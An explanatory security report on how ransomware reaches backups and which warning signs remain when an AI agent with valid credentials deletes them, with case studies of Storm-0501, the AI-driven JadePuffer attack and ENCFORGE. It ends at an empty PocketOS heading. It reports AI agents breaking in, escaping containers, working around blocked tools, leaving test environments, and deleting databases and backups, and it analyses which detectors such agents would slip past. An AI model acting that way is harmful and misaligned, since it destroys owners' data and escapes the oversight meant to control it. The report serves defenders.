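# Ransomware warning signs and backup deletion by AI agents with valid credentials

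## How ransomware reaches backups and which signs give it away

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organization's files so that they can't be read without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. The usual remedy is to restore the files from a backup copy, so ransomware crews try to destroy the backups before they ask for money. Makers of backup systems have responded by watching for signs of an attack in progress: a break-in, an account that suddenly gains more rights, logins spreading from machine to machine, or a burst of encryption.

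Backups can also be destroyed by an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands on a server, often without a person approving each one. The agent's owner usually gives it the access it needs by supplying a password, token or role that the target system accepts as valid. An agent that uses such access is a credentialed agent. It does not need to break in, and it can delete a backup with the same command an administrator would use. How many of the ransomware signs still appear in that case depends on what causes each one.

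### Backups, snapshots and restore points

A backup program copies data to separate storage on a schedule, such as every night. A snapshot records the state of a disk, file system or database at one instant, usually within the storage system that holds the original. Snapshots are quick to make because the system stores only what changes afterwards, but destroying that storage system also destroys the snapshots in it. Windows snapshots are called volume shadow copies. Each backup run or snapshot creates a restore point, a saved state to which the owner can return the system or dataset.

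Storage costs money, so systems automatically delete restore points after a set time, called the retention period. If someone deletes a backup before then, soft delete keeps it recoverable for a fixed number of days. Nobody can change or delete an immutable backup until its retention period ends.

Much of this management happens on the control plane, the interface through which people and programs create, change and delete storage, servers and backups. Someone can delete a thousand snapshots through it without opening a file, so a detector that inspects file contents would miss the deletion. The deletion normally leaves entries in the audit log, which records who called which operation and when.

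### Recovery denial

A victim with working backups has less reason to pay. The British security company Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organizations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year (*The State of Ransomware 2026*, 2026). Attackers encrypted data in 56 percent of the attacks. Of the victims whose data was encrypted, 66 percent recovered from backups and 48 percent paid the ransom, so at least 14 percent did both. The median payment was $769,000.

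*M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations from 2025. It reports that ransomware operators have shifted their main objective from data theft to "deliberate recovery denial". They target backup systems, the identity services that control who can log in, and the consoles that manage virtual machines.

In one of Mandiant's cases, the intruders took over the servers that manage backups and decrypted the credentials in their configuration database. They used those credentials to access the storage controllers and cloud accounts, then wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage and dozens of local backups. In another attack, the intruders deleted only the backup configurations. The data survived because it was on immutable storage, but the victim could no longer reach it through the backup platform and needed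 lengthy help from the vendor before recovery could start.

The wiped cloud storage is the case closest to what an agent with valid credentials could do. Once the intruders had the right credentials, they needed only plain deletion commands, not encryption. But they first had to steal those credentials, which took several steps that a defender might have noticed.

### The kill chain and ATT&CK

Security teams describe such steps with a kill chain, the sequence of stages an intruder passes through from getting in to doing damage. The term comes from American military targeting doctrine. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied it to computer intrusions while working at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Their chain has seven stages:

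1. Reconnaissance: the intruder selects and researches a target.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs malicious code and an exploit into a deliverable file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, by email for example.
4. Exploitation: a software flaw or a deceived user sets the code running.
5. Installation: the code plants a backdoor.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the intruder's server and takes orders from it.
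7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines.

Defenders like the model because each stage depends on the one before. An intruder has to complete every stage, so blocking any one of them defeats the attack. Detecting one stage also implies that the earlier ones have already succeeded, so investigators know where to look next.

Hutchins and colleagues drew up a matrix of defensive tools for each stage of an attack. For detection, they list web analytics against reconnaissance, a vigilant user against delivery, and network or host intrusion detection systems for the other stages before the last. For the last stage, actions on objectives, they list only the audit log. An actor that already has valid access starts at this stage, so defenders have no chance to stop it during the six earlier ones. Hutchins and colleagues had espionage groups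 in mind, which mostly wanted to copy data out, and they mention attacks on availability only briefly, as a possible objective.

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, maintains a more detailed catalog of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK. It has separate categories for privilege escalation and lateral movement. It also has separate entries for three techniques that a ransomware attack usually combines. *Data Encrypted for Impact* covers the encryption, *Data Destruction* covers deleting or overwriting data to interrupt availability, and *Inhibit System Recovery* covers removing or switching off whatever would help the victim recover, such as backup catalogs and shadow copies.

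In the cloud, attackers can inhibit recovery by disabling backup policies or deleting snapshots, database backups, machine images and earlier versions of stored objects, according to *T1490 Inhibit System Recovery*, a page from the MITRE-linked Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The center also lists machine images under data destruction, so the distinction between live data and recovery data is not always clear. The separate entries are still useful because an attacker can encrypt data, destroy it or inhibit recovery without doing the other two.

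### What each stage leaves behind

A 2025 intrusion that Mandiant reconstructed shows the whole sequence. A browser on the victim's network loaded a compromised website, which planted a small downloader. About 70 minutes later, the group behind the downloader handed the machine to a second group, which began working interactively inside the network some 45 minutes after that. The second group dumped credentials, moved from machine to machine and copied out terabytes of data. It then destroyed the system backups before deploying the ransomware. An alert on encryption might have saved some of the live files, but it would have come too late to save the backups.

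Initial access, when an outsider first gets into a system, can show up as an exploited server, a run of failed passwords, a malicious download or a login from an unfamiliar place. The date of such a trace is the most useful detail for a backup team, because a restore point from before the first access contains nothing the intruder planted. An early alert also gives the team time to isolate the backup system from the rest of the network.

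However, human intruders also often log in with valid credentials and leave no visible sign of a break-in, so this pattern is not peculiar to AI agents. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyzes 661 incidents that the company handled between November 2024 and October 2025, and attributes 67 percent of root causes to compromised identity. For 42 percent, investigators could establish only that the intruder had working credentials, not how they had obtained them. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the most common way in was a foothold that another group had gained earlier, at 30 percent, while stolen credentials accounted for 10 percent. In *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, Chapman (2026) considers the true share of stolen credentials most likely far higher, because many remote logins appear in the records without any sign of password guessing.

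Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than the account or program started with. On Windows networks the main target is Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users, groups and machines, because anyone who controls it can give themselves access to almost everything that relies on it. Sophos measured a median of 3.4 hours between an intruder's entry and the first attempt to compromise Active Directory. Typical signs of an attack on it are new administrator accounts, unexpected certificates and a copy of the whole directory database. Mandiant saw attackers exploit badly configured certificate templates to create administrator accounts that bypassed multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

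If backup administrators log in through the same directory as everyone else, an intruder who gains control of the directory also gains control of the backups. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by a Mandiant vice president (Kutscher, 2026), therefore recommends separating backup environments from the corporate directory and using immutable storage. The 3.4 hours also give a rough idea of how long an alert can wait. An analyst who reads Saturday night's alert on Monday morning has probably missed the chance to keep the intruder out of the directory.

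Lateral movement, the step from one compromised machine or account to others, leaves unusual connections inside the network. Sophos found attackers using remote desktop sessions internally in 66 percent of its cases. Administrators use the same tool every day, so the sign of an intruder is an odd combination of account, machine and hour. To protect backups from this movement, defenders can put the backup servers on a separate network segment that accepts administration only from a few hardened workstations. A login attempt from anywhere else then fails, or at least stands out. In its entry on disk wiping, MITRE ATT&CK (2020) also advises storing backups off the system they protect. Monitoring can still miss lateral movement. Chapman recounts cases from the security firm CrowdStrike in which intruders touched only one monitored machine during a three-hour attack.

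Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and their detection. It is less a trace than a measure of how long the other traces went unnoticed, and it determines how far back a clean restore point has to lie. The published medians cover quite different sets of victims:

| Dataset | Incidents | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | All investigations | 14 days |
| Mandiant, 2025 | Ransomware, all cases | 9 days |
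| Mandiant, 2025 | Ransomware, attackers announced themselves | 5 days |
| Mandiant, 2025 | Ransomware, outside party warned the victim | 8 days |
| Mandiant, 2025 | Ransomware, victim discovered it internally | 12 days |
| Sophos, Nov. 2024 to Oct. 2025 | All 661 cases | 3 days |
| Sophos, same period | Incident-response cases | 5 days |
| Sophos, same period | Customers of its managed monitoring service | 2 days |

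Sophos' three-day median covers network breaches and data theft as well as ransomware, and 69 percent of the cases come from customers whose networks the company already monitors. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) describes the interval as running from the start of malicious activity to its detection. Mandiant's 14-day figure includes espionage groups and North Korean IT workers employed under false identities, both with a median stay of 122 days. Chapman's general caution that each firm's statistics reflect its own clients applies here, so an average of the two datasets would not describe either group.

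The spread of dwell times is more useful than the median for choosing a retention period. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, 48.1 percent of victims discovered the intrusion within a week and another 29.6 percent within eight to 30 days. The remaining 22 percent or so took longer than a month. With one week of retention, about half of these organizations would have had no restore point older than the intrusion, and with 30 days, more than a fifth would have had none. A backup from the dwell period can still be useful because encryption comes last and the files may be intact, but the system images may contain the intruder's backdoor. Mandiant therefore advises restoring first into an isolated environment, where staff can clean and check the systems before reconnecting them.

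In Mandiant's data, the share of ransomware cases discovered within a week fell from 56.5 percent in 2024 to 48.1 percent in 2025. Claims that ransomware keeps getting faster, including Mandiant's own description of collapsing dwell times, therefore need some care. In 44 percent of the 2025 cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from a ransom demand or the ransomware itself, which means that either no earlier signs appeared or nobody acted on them.

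Encryption is the most visible stage. Large numbers of files change in a short time, often get a new extension, and turn into data that looks random. Analysts measure this randomness as entropy, from 0 to 8 bits per byte, and encrypted data is close to 8. Akira, the ransomware Mandiant encountered most often in 2025, also leaves a ransom note in each affected directory, stops a list of running programs and deletes the Windows shadow copies. MITRE ATT&CK's *Behavioral Detection for T1490* (2025) lists the use of Windows' own utilities to delete shadow copies or backup catalogs among the signs to look for. A backup system that detects encryption in time can lock the last good snapshot against deletion and flag later restore points as suspect.

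The hour of an attack is a weaker sign than Sophos's figures first suggest. Sophos found that attackers deployed 88 percent of ransomware outside the victim's business hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday. Those hours make up only 50 of the week's 168, so 70 percent of attacks at random times would also fall outside them. A deletion at 3 a.m. deserves a second look, but happening during the working day doesn't make a deletion any safer.

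### Three kinds of damage

An account with permission to delete data has simpler ways than encryption to make it unavailable. One is to delete live data, such as the database behind a running application. People notice quickly because their work stops, and any intact restore point can recover everything except changes made since the last backup.

Applications keep running after their backups are deleted, so the owner may discover the loss only when something else breaks and there is nothing to restore from. If the live data is deleted too, an outage becomes a permanent loss. Soft delete and immutability are meant to protect against backup deletion.

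Overwriting live data works more slowly. If a program replaces correct records with wrong or empty ones, the next scheduled backup copies the wrong records and finishes without an error. With nightly backups and 30 days of retention, the owner has about a month to notice before the last correct copy expires. Immutability does not extend that month, because it protects the damaged copies as well as the good ones, and the good ones are older and expire first. Overwriting is also harder to see from outside than deletion, because the dataset can keep the same file names and nearly the same size instead of losing files.

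### Silent detectors and the claim to test

A detector is silent when it works as documented but raises no alert. For example, an entropy detector is silent about a deleted folder because there are no bytes left to measure. Missing logs are a separate problem, because a detector can't be judged without them. Sophos often found logs missing, in part because some firewalls keep them for only seven days by default, or even 24 hours. A third problem is a late alert, which arrives after the restore points are gone.

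An AI agent that already holds every right it needs and uses them in one step produces no signals of entry, escalation or movement, almost by definition. An agent can still produce warning signs if it has to search for a credential, widen its own rights or cross to another machine, or if it encrypts data. Incident statistics cannot show how often AI agents produce these signs, because they overwhelmingly describe human crews. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and Sophos' responders verified only one attacker's use of generative AI in the period, a deepfake video. The question has to be tested on individual incidents, by checking whether each signal would have been absent, come too late, or come while there was still a restore point to save.

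## Storm-0501: a human intruder who deleted Azure backups without malware

A detector that misses an AI agent deleting backups might also miss a person doing it, so an attack by human intruders is a useful baseline. Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that attacked American school districts with ransomware in 2021 and later turned to healthcare. In August 2025, Microsoft reported that the group had copied a large company's data out of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and then deleted the originals and many of the backups. The group deleted them with Azure's ordinary management operations and used no ransomware program.

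The group had previously relied on encryption, and MITRE ATT&CK lists six ransomware families that it has used. In the attacks that Microsoft's *Storm-0501* described in September 2024, the group already had administrator rights in victims' cloud directories, but used them to set up a way back in. To do damage, it sent Embargo ransomware to machines on the victim's own network, where encrypted files got new extensions such as ".embargo". A file-encryption detector on those machines would have had many encrypted files to detect.

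### Partial monitoring

The victim in the 2025 account consisted of several subsidiaries. Each ran its own Active Directory domain, a set of users and machines under one directory, and the domains accepted one another's logins. The subsidiaries also had separate Azure tenants. A tenant is one organization's section of Microsoft's cloud, with its own user directory, called Entra ID. Synchronization servers copied accounts and password data from the local domains to the tenants so employees could use the same password in both.

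Only one tenant had Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which monitors individual computers for suspicious behavior. Only one of the compromised domains had it on a significant share of machines. The intruders checked whether Defender was running on the machines they reached, which Microsoft interprets as a deliberate effort to stay on unmonitored ones. One synchronization server had no Defender at all, and Microsoft believes the intruders used it as a base for moving through the network.

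Detection therefore failed partly because there were no detectors in the right places. Installing Defender on the remaining machines would have reduced this problem, which is different from a working detector that fails to raise an alert. Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, told CyberScoop that the group exploits gaps between local and cloud security.

### From the local network to the cloud

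Microsoft's 2025 account starts after the intruders had gained administrator rights over a domain, so it does not cover how they broke in. Microsoft says that in earlier attacks the group got in through access brokers, who sell entry to compromised networks, or through known flaws in unpatched internet-facing servers.

The early traces were remote administration sessions between machines, in which the intruders queried security software and logged-in users. They then impersonated a domain controller, a server that holds a domain's directory, and requested users' password hashes, the scrambled form in which the directory stores passwords. Real domain controllers exchange this data constantly, so the sign of an attack is a request from a machine that isn't a domain controller. Microsoft notes that this technique often avoids the usual login alerts.

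Next, the intruders took over the account that the synchronization server uses in the cloud, and mapped the users, roles and resources in the first tenant. This account normally performs the same few tasks from the same machine, so Microsoft advises defenders to investigate any departure from its routine. The intruders also tried to sign in as several privileged users, apparently with valid passwords, but multi-factor authentication and other sign-in rules stopped them. These failed logins were a clear warning before the intruders had touched any backups.

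The group moved into another domain, compromised a second synchronization server and repeated the mapping in a second tenant. There it found a non-human account that held the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra ID, and had no second authentication method registered. The intruders reset the account's password in the local directory, and the synchronization service copied the change to the cloud. When they next logged in, Entra ID prompted them to register a new authentication method, and they added one of their own. This left two traces on a Global Administrator account, a password change and a new authentication method.

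The intruders still had to find a machine registered in both the local and the cloud directory, because this account could sign in to the Azure portal only from such a machine. They tried several before finding a server that qualified, and each failure left an entry in the sign-in records.

Many AI agents also use accounts that don't belong to a person. If a company gave an agent an account like this one, the agent would start with the rights that the intruders had to work to get.

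### Taking ownership and copying the data

Once inside the second tenant, the intruders added a trust relationship with a tenant of their own. This let them sign in as almost any of the victim's users, even if someone later changed the stolen account's password. Companies rarely add such trusts, so a new one is a strong warning sign.

A Global Administrator controls the cloud directory but does not automatically have access to the data in Azure. The intruders therefore raised their access and assigned themselves the Owner role on all the victim's subscriptions, the units Azure uses to divide up an organization's resources. Both changes appear in the audit log. An administrator might make either one legitimately, but would seldom need to become Owner of every subscription at once.

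The intruders then surveyed the data, the backups and their protections. They exposed private storage accounts (Azure's containers for files and other data) to the internet, obtained the access keys and copied the contents to their own infrastructure. A sudden large transfer out of a storage account is easy to measure, and the copying was the last major warning before the deletions began. Microsoft does not say when each stage happened, so it is unclear whether a defender who noticed the copying would have had minutes or days to respond.

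### Locks, immutability policies and a deleted key

The intruders deleted disk snapshots, virtual machine restore points, groups of protected machines in the backup vaults, and storage accounts. Storage accounts were the main target in this attack and in all the group's other Azure campaigns that Microsoft investigated.

Two kinds of protection blocked some of the deletions. A resource lock, while in place, prevents anyone from deleting or changing a resource, whatever their permissions. An immutability policy prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting stored data. When deletions failed, the intruders tried to delete the protections themselves. They removed multiple locks and policies and then erased more data, but they could not remove some of the immutability policies.

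Microsoft doesn't explain why the intruder could delete some immutability policies but not others. The most likely reason is that some weren't locked. Azure lets administrators test a policy before they lock it, and they can delete it until then. Nobody can delete a locked policy while it protects data. A backup team that sees "immutable" on a settings page should check whether the policy is locked.

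A resource lock is weaker, since an Owner can remove it, but the removal is recorded in the audit log before the data is deleted. Companies delete old snapshots every day as their retention periods end, but few have a routine reason to remove the lock from a backup. It is an even stronger warning sign when a deletion fails, someone removes the lock, and a second attempt to delete the same resource succeeds. An administrator closing down an old project could produce the same sequence, so it doesn't prove an attack, but it does justify an immediate call to whoever owns the account.

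An alert on lock removal may still come too late, because a script can delete the resource a second after removing its lock. Denying the right to remove locks to any account that routinely deletes things is safer. Azure's Owner role has this right, but the Contributor role can delete most resources without being able to remove their locks, so it is the better of the two for an agent that cleans up old resources.

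The intruders created a new key in Azure's key storage service and used it to encrypt the storage account data they could not delete. The victim could still read this data, because Azure decrypts it automatically for anyone with the right permissions. The intruders then deleted the key, but Azure's soft delete keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, so the victim could restore it and read the data again. Microsoft recommends purge protection, which prevents anyone from permanently erasing a deleted key before that period ends.

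### Why encryption alerts had nothing to detect

Azure Backup has an optional safeguard against ransomware on virtual machines. When Microsoft's security software detects ransomware on a machine, an automated workflow disables the machine's backup policy so that existing restore points do not expire while staff investigate. According to Microsoft's documentation, the workflow responds to high-severity alerts with "Malware or ransomware" in their names. The alerts Microsoft lists include those for signs of the Petya ransomware and for behavior similar to ransomware.

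Such a safeguard would not have triggered during Storm-0501's mass deletion, and neither would a detector that measures entropy. The intruders deleted the snapshots and storage accounts from outside the virtual machines, through the control plane. They ran no ransomware on the machines and changed no files inside them.

An entropy detector would probably have missed even the later encryption. Azure decrypts data before delivering it, so a program with permission to read a file would have received the same bytes as before. After the intruders deleted the key, the program would have received an error and no bytes to measure.

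Whether encryption alerts fire therefore depends on the method of destruction. They do not fire when a human or an AI agent deletes backups through the control plane.

### Subtracting the steps an agent does not need

A human intruder and a credentialed agent differ mostly in what they do before the deletion. Microsoft listed alerts that apply to each stage of the Storm-0501 attack but did not say which of them fired. The table pairs each trace of the attack with one of these alerts, if any applies, and shows whether an agent that had Owner rights from the start would leave the same trace.

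| Trace in the Storm-0501 attack | Example of an alert Microsoft lists | Expected from an agent that starts as Owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries about security software and users | Suspicious sequence of exploration activities | No |
| Remote sessions between machines | Suspicious remote PowerShell execution | No |
| Request for password hashes | Suspected DCSync attack | No |
| Logins with stolen credentials | Authentication with compromised credentials | No |
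| New authentication method on an administrator account | None specific to this step | No |
| New trust relationship | Backdoor creation using AADInternals tool | No |
| Raised access and self-assigned Owner role | Suspicious elevate access operation | No |
| Mapping of cloud users, roles and resources | AzureHound tool invocation detected | Possibly, in part |
| Bulk copying of data | Unusual amount of data extracted from a storage account | No |
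| Removal of locks and immutability policies | None specific to this step | Only if they block a deletion |
| Deletion of snapshots, restore points and storage accounts | Suspicious backup resource deletion | Yes |
| New encryption key | Suspicious invocation of a high-risk "Credential Access" operation | No |

Nine of the twelve traces disappear when an agent simply deletes the backups, because deletion doesn't require the steps that left them. An agent with a valid credential doesn't need to steal another, and one with Owner rights doesn't need to assign them to itself. It can return with the same credential, so it doesn't need a hidden way back in. Storm-0501 copied the data and created the encryption key to extort money, which an agent doing a job for its owner has no reason to do. An agent could still take any of these steps if it strayed far enough from its task.

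Two of the three remaining traces are uncertain. An agent may list the resources in a subscription before deleting some of them, but administrators and their scripts do this all the time. AzureHound, the tool in Microsoft's alert, maps permissions and possible routes of attack, and an agent that is only looking for old snapshots would have no use for it. If locks block a deletion, the agent may remove them, or it may stop at the first error. If there are no locks and the agent already knows the backups' names, only the deletion calls are left.

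Microsoft's search query for defenders leads to much the same result. It looks for 12 Azure management operations that the group used. An agent with Owner rights could skip six of them: raising access, assigning roles, changing storage settings, reading access keys, creating a key vault and setting up encryption. Two others remove locks and immutability policies, so defenders can search for this step even though Microsoft lists no specific alert for it. The remaining four delete snapshots, restore points, groups of protected machines and storage accounts.

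Microsoft lists four alerts for the destructive stage, and some of them also depend on earlier stages of an attack. One fires only if the user has an active session on a device involved in an attempted credential theft. It could work well against Storm-0501 but would not fire for an agent using its own credential, because there was no theft. Another covers unusual deletions inside a storage account and, judging by its name, might not fire when someone deletes the whole account. The remaining two cover suspicious deletion of backup resources and high-risk operations that could cause damage.

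Microsoft's *Alerts for Resource Manager* lists a separate version of the high-risk operations alert for service principals, the identities that programs use to sign in to Azure, so the alert can cover an agent that has its own service principal. But the documentation does not give a threshold, and it warns that the activity might be legitimate. The alert on raised access fires because the account rarely performs that operation. If the deletion alerts work similarly, an agent that deletes test environments every day would gradually make deletion look normal for its account. A rule that counts deletions avoids this problem. For example, Elastic's *Azure Compute Restore Point Collections Deleted* describes a rule that fires when one user deletes several restore point collections within a short time.

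In Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Actor Deletes Data and Backups Post-Exfiltration on Azure*, DeGrippo predicted that other attackers would probably adopt Storm-0501's technique. In June 2026, ten months after Microsoft's account of Storm-0501, a different group deleted storage accounts in another Azure environment. The attackers used two compromised service principals, and Weizman and Mudi (2026) call the attack "agentic-driven" in *Storm-3168*. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*, the compromised identity already held the roles needed for the deletions, so the attackers did not have to make themselves Owner first.

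The attackers did have to find their targets. One service principal carried out more than 300 read operations over about 15.5 hours. That is a much longer trail than the "possibly, in part" in the table suggests. The other then made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. Resource locks and deletion protection blocked some of the attempts, but an analyst who waited for the first deletion alert would have had almost no time to save the rest. The hours of reading offered a much better chance to intervene, if someone was tracking what the service principal normally read.

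## JadePuffer: an AI agent that attacked from outside

On July 1, 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack that it believes an AI agent carried out from the break-in to the ransom note. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) calls it the first documented case of agentic ransomware and names its operator JadePuffer. According to CyberScoop, the attack took place in late June. The agent left traces at nearly every stage of the kill chain, so the general claim that AI agents never leave such traces is false.

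### From a Langflow server to a production database

The agent got in through Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. Older versions let anyone who can reach the server run code on it without logging in. According to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in April 2025, but this server still had it. The server may have been a decoy that Sysdig set up to record attackers. Clark never says so, but he mentions "planted" text and a file that the agent saved "inside the jail".

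Once inside, the agent identified the machine and searched it for passwords and keys to databases, cloud accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and AI services. It copied Langflow's own database, read the copy and deleted it. Then it scanned the internal network and tried default passwords on the services it found. One password opened a file store that included backups. The agent listed these and downloaded a file of credentials, but Clark does not report that it did anything else with the backups. To keep its access to the Langflow server, it added a scheduled task that contacted the attackers' server every 30 minutes.

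The real target was a separate production server, also exposed to the internet. It ran a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba service that stores settings for a company's programs and helps them find one another. The agent logged in to the database as root, the account with full rights. It attacked Nacos in several ways at once, created an administrator account there, and spent about eight minutes looking for a way from the database into the underlying system.

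The agent then encrypted all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in a new database table. It also deleted the table of earlier configuration versions, which administrators use to undo a bad change. That table was the closest thing to a backup that the agent is known to have destroyed. Finally, it deleted entire databases. The agent claimed in a code comment that the attackers had a copy of the data on another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of one.

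The agent's code displayed the encryption key once without saving it or sending it anywhere, so Clark concludes that paying the ransom would not have recovered the settings, which were effectively deleted. Commvault's *Sysdig Calls JadePuffer the First Documented Agentic Ransomware Attack* argues that many recovery plans leave out configuration stores like Nacos. Commvault sells backup software, so it has an interest in saying this, but a restored customer database is of limited use if the company's programs can't find it.

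### Evidence that a model was driving

Sysdig captured more than 600 payloads, the pieces of code the agent sent to run on its targets. Many contained comments explaining what each step was for or which databases to delete first. People rarely annotate commands they will use only once, while language models do so by default. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could still have pasted it in.

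The timing makes that unlikely, at least for some steps. At 19:34:36 UTC, the agent failed to log in with its new Nacos administrator account. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible explanations. After 31 seconds it sent a 15-line correction that deleted the account and recreated it by a different method, and 11 seconds after that the login worked. A person would have needed longer just to read the error and write the code. The agent also tailored its other corrections to what had gone wrong, which a script that only retries could not do.

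A fast correction does not show who chose the task, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* describes a September 2026 attack in which a new version followed a failed command within 40 to 101 seconds, even if it was a complete rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes. The security company Bitdefender attributes this pattern to a person choosing the tasks and a model handling the retries. JadePuffer's 31 seconds was also the time for a retry, and Clark gives few times for the gaps between tasks.

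Clark's other two lines of evidence are harder to assess. One is that the agent read text on the target and responded in a way that, he says, made sense only if it had understood the text. He does not describe the text or the response. The other is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, a well-known example from developer documentation that a model might have reproduced from its training data. But the address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Sysdig could not tell whether the operator controlled it.

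Sysdig could not identify the model or see its instructions. The agent stole keys for several companies' AI services, but Clark told TechCrunch that these did not indicate which model was behind the attack, Silicon Canals reports. In his first report, Clark also wrote that the origin of the root credentials was unknown. He later said that someone had obtained them in an earlier compromise and given them to the operation, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. A person had also chosen the victim and set up the attackers' servers.

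"End to end" therefore fairly describes only the technical work. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks the operator was an amateur, because they let the agent encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the key. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes him objecting to reports that leave out the operator. The Decoder adds that neither the victim, the police nor another security company had confirmed the attack, and that Sysdig sells products that detect this kind of activity.

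### ENCFORGE

Later in July, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported that the operator had returned to the same Langflow server with ENCFORGE, a purpose-built ransomware program. It encrypts about 180 file types, including AI models and their training datasets. The ransom note gave the same email address as before.

The agent's first attempt to download ENCFORGE failed. In less than five and a half minutes, it found another route by writing a series of scripts that took it out of the container (the isolated environment in which Langflow ran) and onto the host machine with full rights. It then did a trial run and started encrypting files. How much it encrypted is unknown. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) notes that Sysdig observed only one session, named no victim and published no count of encrypted files.

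File monitors can detect ENCFORGE because it stops programs that have files open, adds ".locked" to the name of each file it encrypts and leaves ransom notes. Encrypted models can be restored if someone has backed them up. Clark writes that this often isn't possible, but he also recommends keeping offline or immutable snapshots of models. With a recent snapshot, the owner loses only the training done since it was taken, rather than the $75,000 to $500,000 that Clark estimates it costs to rebuild a model.

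### Signals at each stage

The first campaign produced most of the signals that human ransomware crews produce, and most of them came before any damage:

| Stage | Trace the agent left | Damage by then |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Code run on the Langflow server without a login | None |
| Search for credentials | Reads of stored keys and a copy of Langflow's database | None |
| Lateral movement | Network scan, attempts with default passwords, root login to the production database | None |
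| Persistence | Scheduled task contacting an outside server | None |
| Privilege escalation | New Nacos administrator and probes of the underlying system | None |
| Encryption | 1,342 items encrypted, originals and history deleted | Nacos settings lost |
| Ransom note | New table with a demand for payment | Nacos settings lost |
| Destruction | Entire databases deleted | Databases lost |

Sysdig is most confident about detecting the activity in the first row. Clark says a tool that watches for programs started by a web application will catch this kind of entry, whatever code the attacker runs. He also recommends alerts on scheduled tasks that make outbound connections and on malicious behavior by database processes. For the ENCFORGE campaign, he adds alerts on an application that tries to create containers, on containers with full access to the host, and on large numbers of new ".locked"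 files.

These alerts would go off whether a person or an AI agent took the same steps. Tools that look for known malicious files would have done worse. When Sysdig checked ENCFORGE against common threat intelligence tools, none recognized it.

An entropy detector might have missed the encryption in the first campaign. The agent stored the encrypted settings as text, in an encoding that uses 64 characters. Such text has an entropy of at most about 6 bits per byte (the base-2 logarithm of 64), so a detector that looks for values close to 8 could miss it. The deleted tables and the ransom note would have been much clearer signs, but they appeared only after the settings were gone.

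AI agents can be easier to notice than people. Google's threat analysts found that the agent frameworks attackers currently use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The analysts expect the frameworks to become stealthier. JadePuffer's comments are one such trace, and Clark suggests using them to work out what an attacker intends. However, the agent encoded its code before sending it, so a monitoring tool would have to decode it first.

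### How much time machine speed leaves

Roey Eliyahu, head of the security company Salt Security, said in ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* that the time between the first signal and serious damage is "now measured in seconds, not hours". The 31-second correction doesn't support a claim that broad, because it was one step in a longer attack. Searching the database's surroundings alone took about eight minutes, and Clark does not say how long the whole operation lasted.

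Other agents have taken far longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an attack on a telecommunications provider in which an agent worked for more than two weeks while its operator checked in now and then. When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement.

Machine speed shortens the delay that an obstacle causes. A failed login or a blocked download might hold up a human intruder long enough for an analyst to read the alert. JadePuffer's agent got past one such obstacle in under a minute and another in under six. At that speed, an alert that waits in a queue for half an hour is of little use, so the first response has to be automatic, such as cutting the affected server off from the network.

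Quickly isolating the Langflow server, which the agent worked from, would have interrupted the attack but might not have saved the database. The database was open to the internet and the operator already had the root password, so the agent could have resumed from another machine. Closing the database to outside connections, which Clark also recommends, would have been more reliable.

### Breaking in and starting with access

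JadePuffer's agent left so many traces largely because it started from outside, as Storm-0501's human intruders did. An actor's initial access therefore affects how many traces it leaves more than whether it is a person or a model.

With the root password for the production database server, the agent could have deleted the databases as soon as it logged in. It did not need a Nacos administrator account or a way into the underlying system. If it had gone straight to the deletions, the only earlier sign on that server would have been a root login from an unfamiliar address. That sign would also have been missing if the agent had been working for the database's owner from its usual machine.

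An agent with valid credentials can still produce warning signs if those credentials don't let it delete backups. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) describes how the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave its agents working logins to victims' networks. The logins did not let the agents delete backups. To get further access, the agents mapped the networks, searched shared folders for passwords and moved from machine to machine, and one operator told them to find the backup servers. An operator also had to tell an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something "less noisy".

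An agent can also leave its permitted systems without a criminal operator. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had got out of test environments and entered other organizations' systems, which ITPro describes as a loss of control. An agent that starts inside may also have to search for the access it needs, but the search can be short. At the software company PocketOS, the agent only had to find a token in a file.

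## PocketOS: an AI agent deleted a database and its backups with one API call

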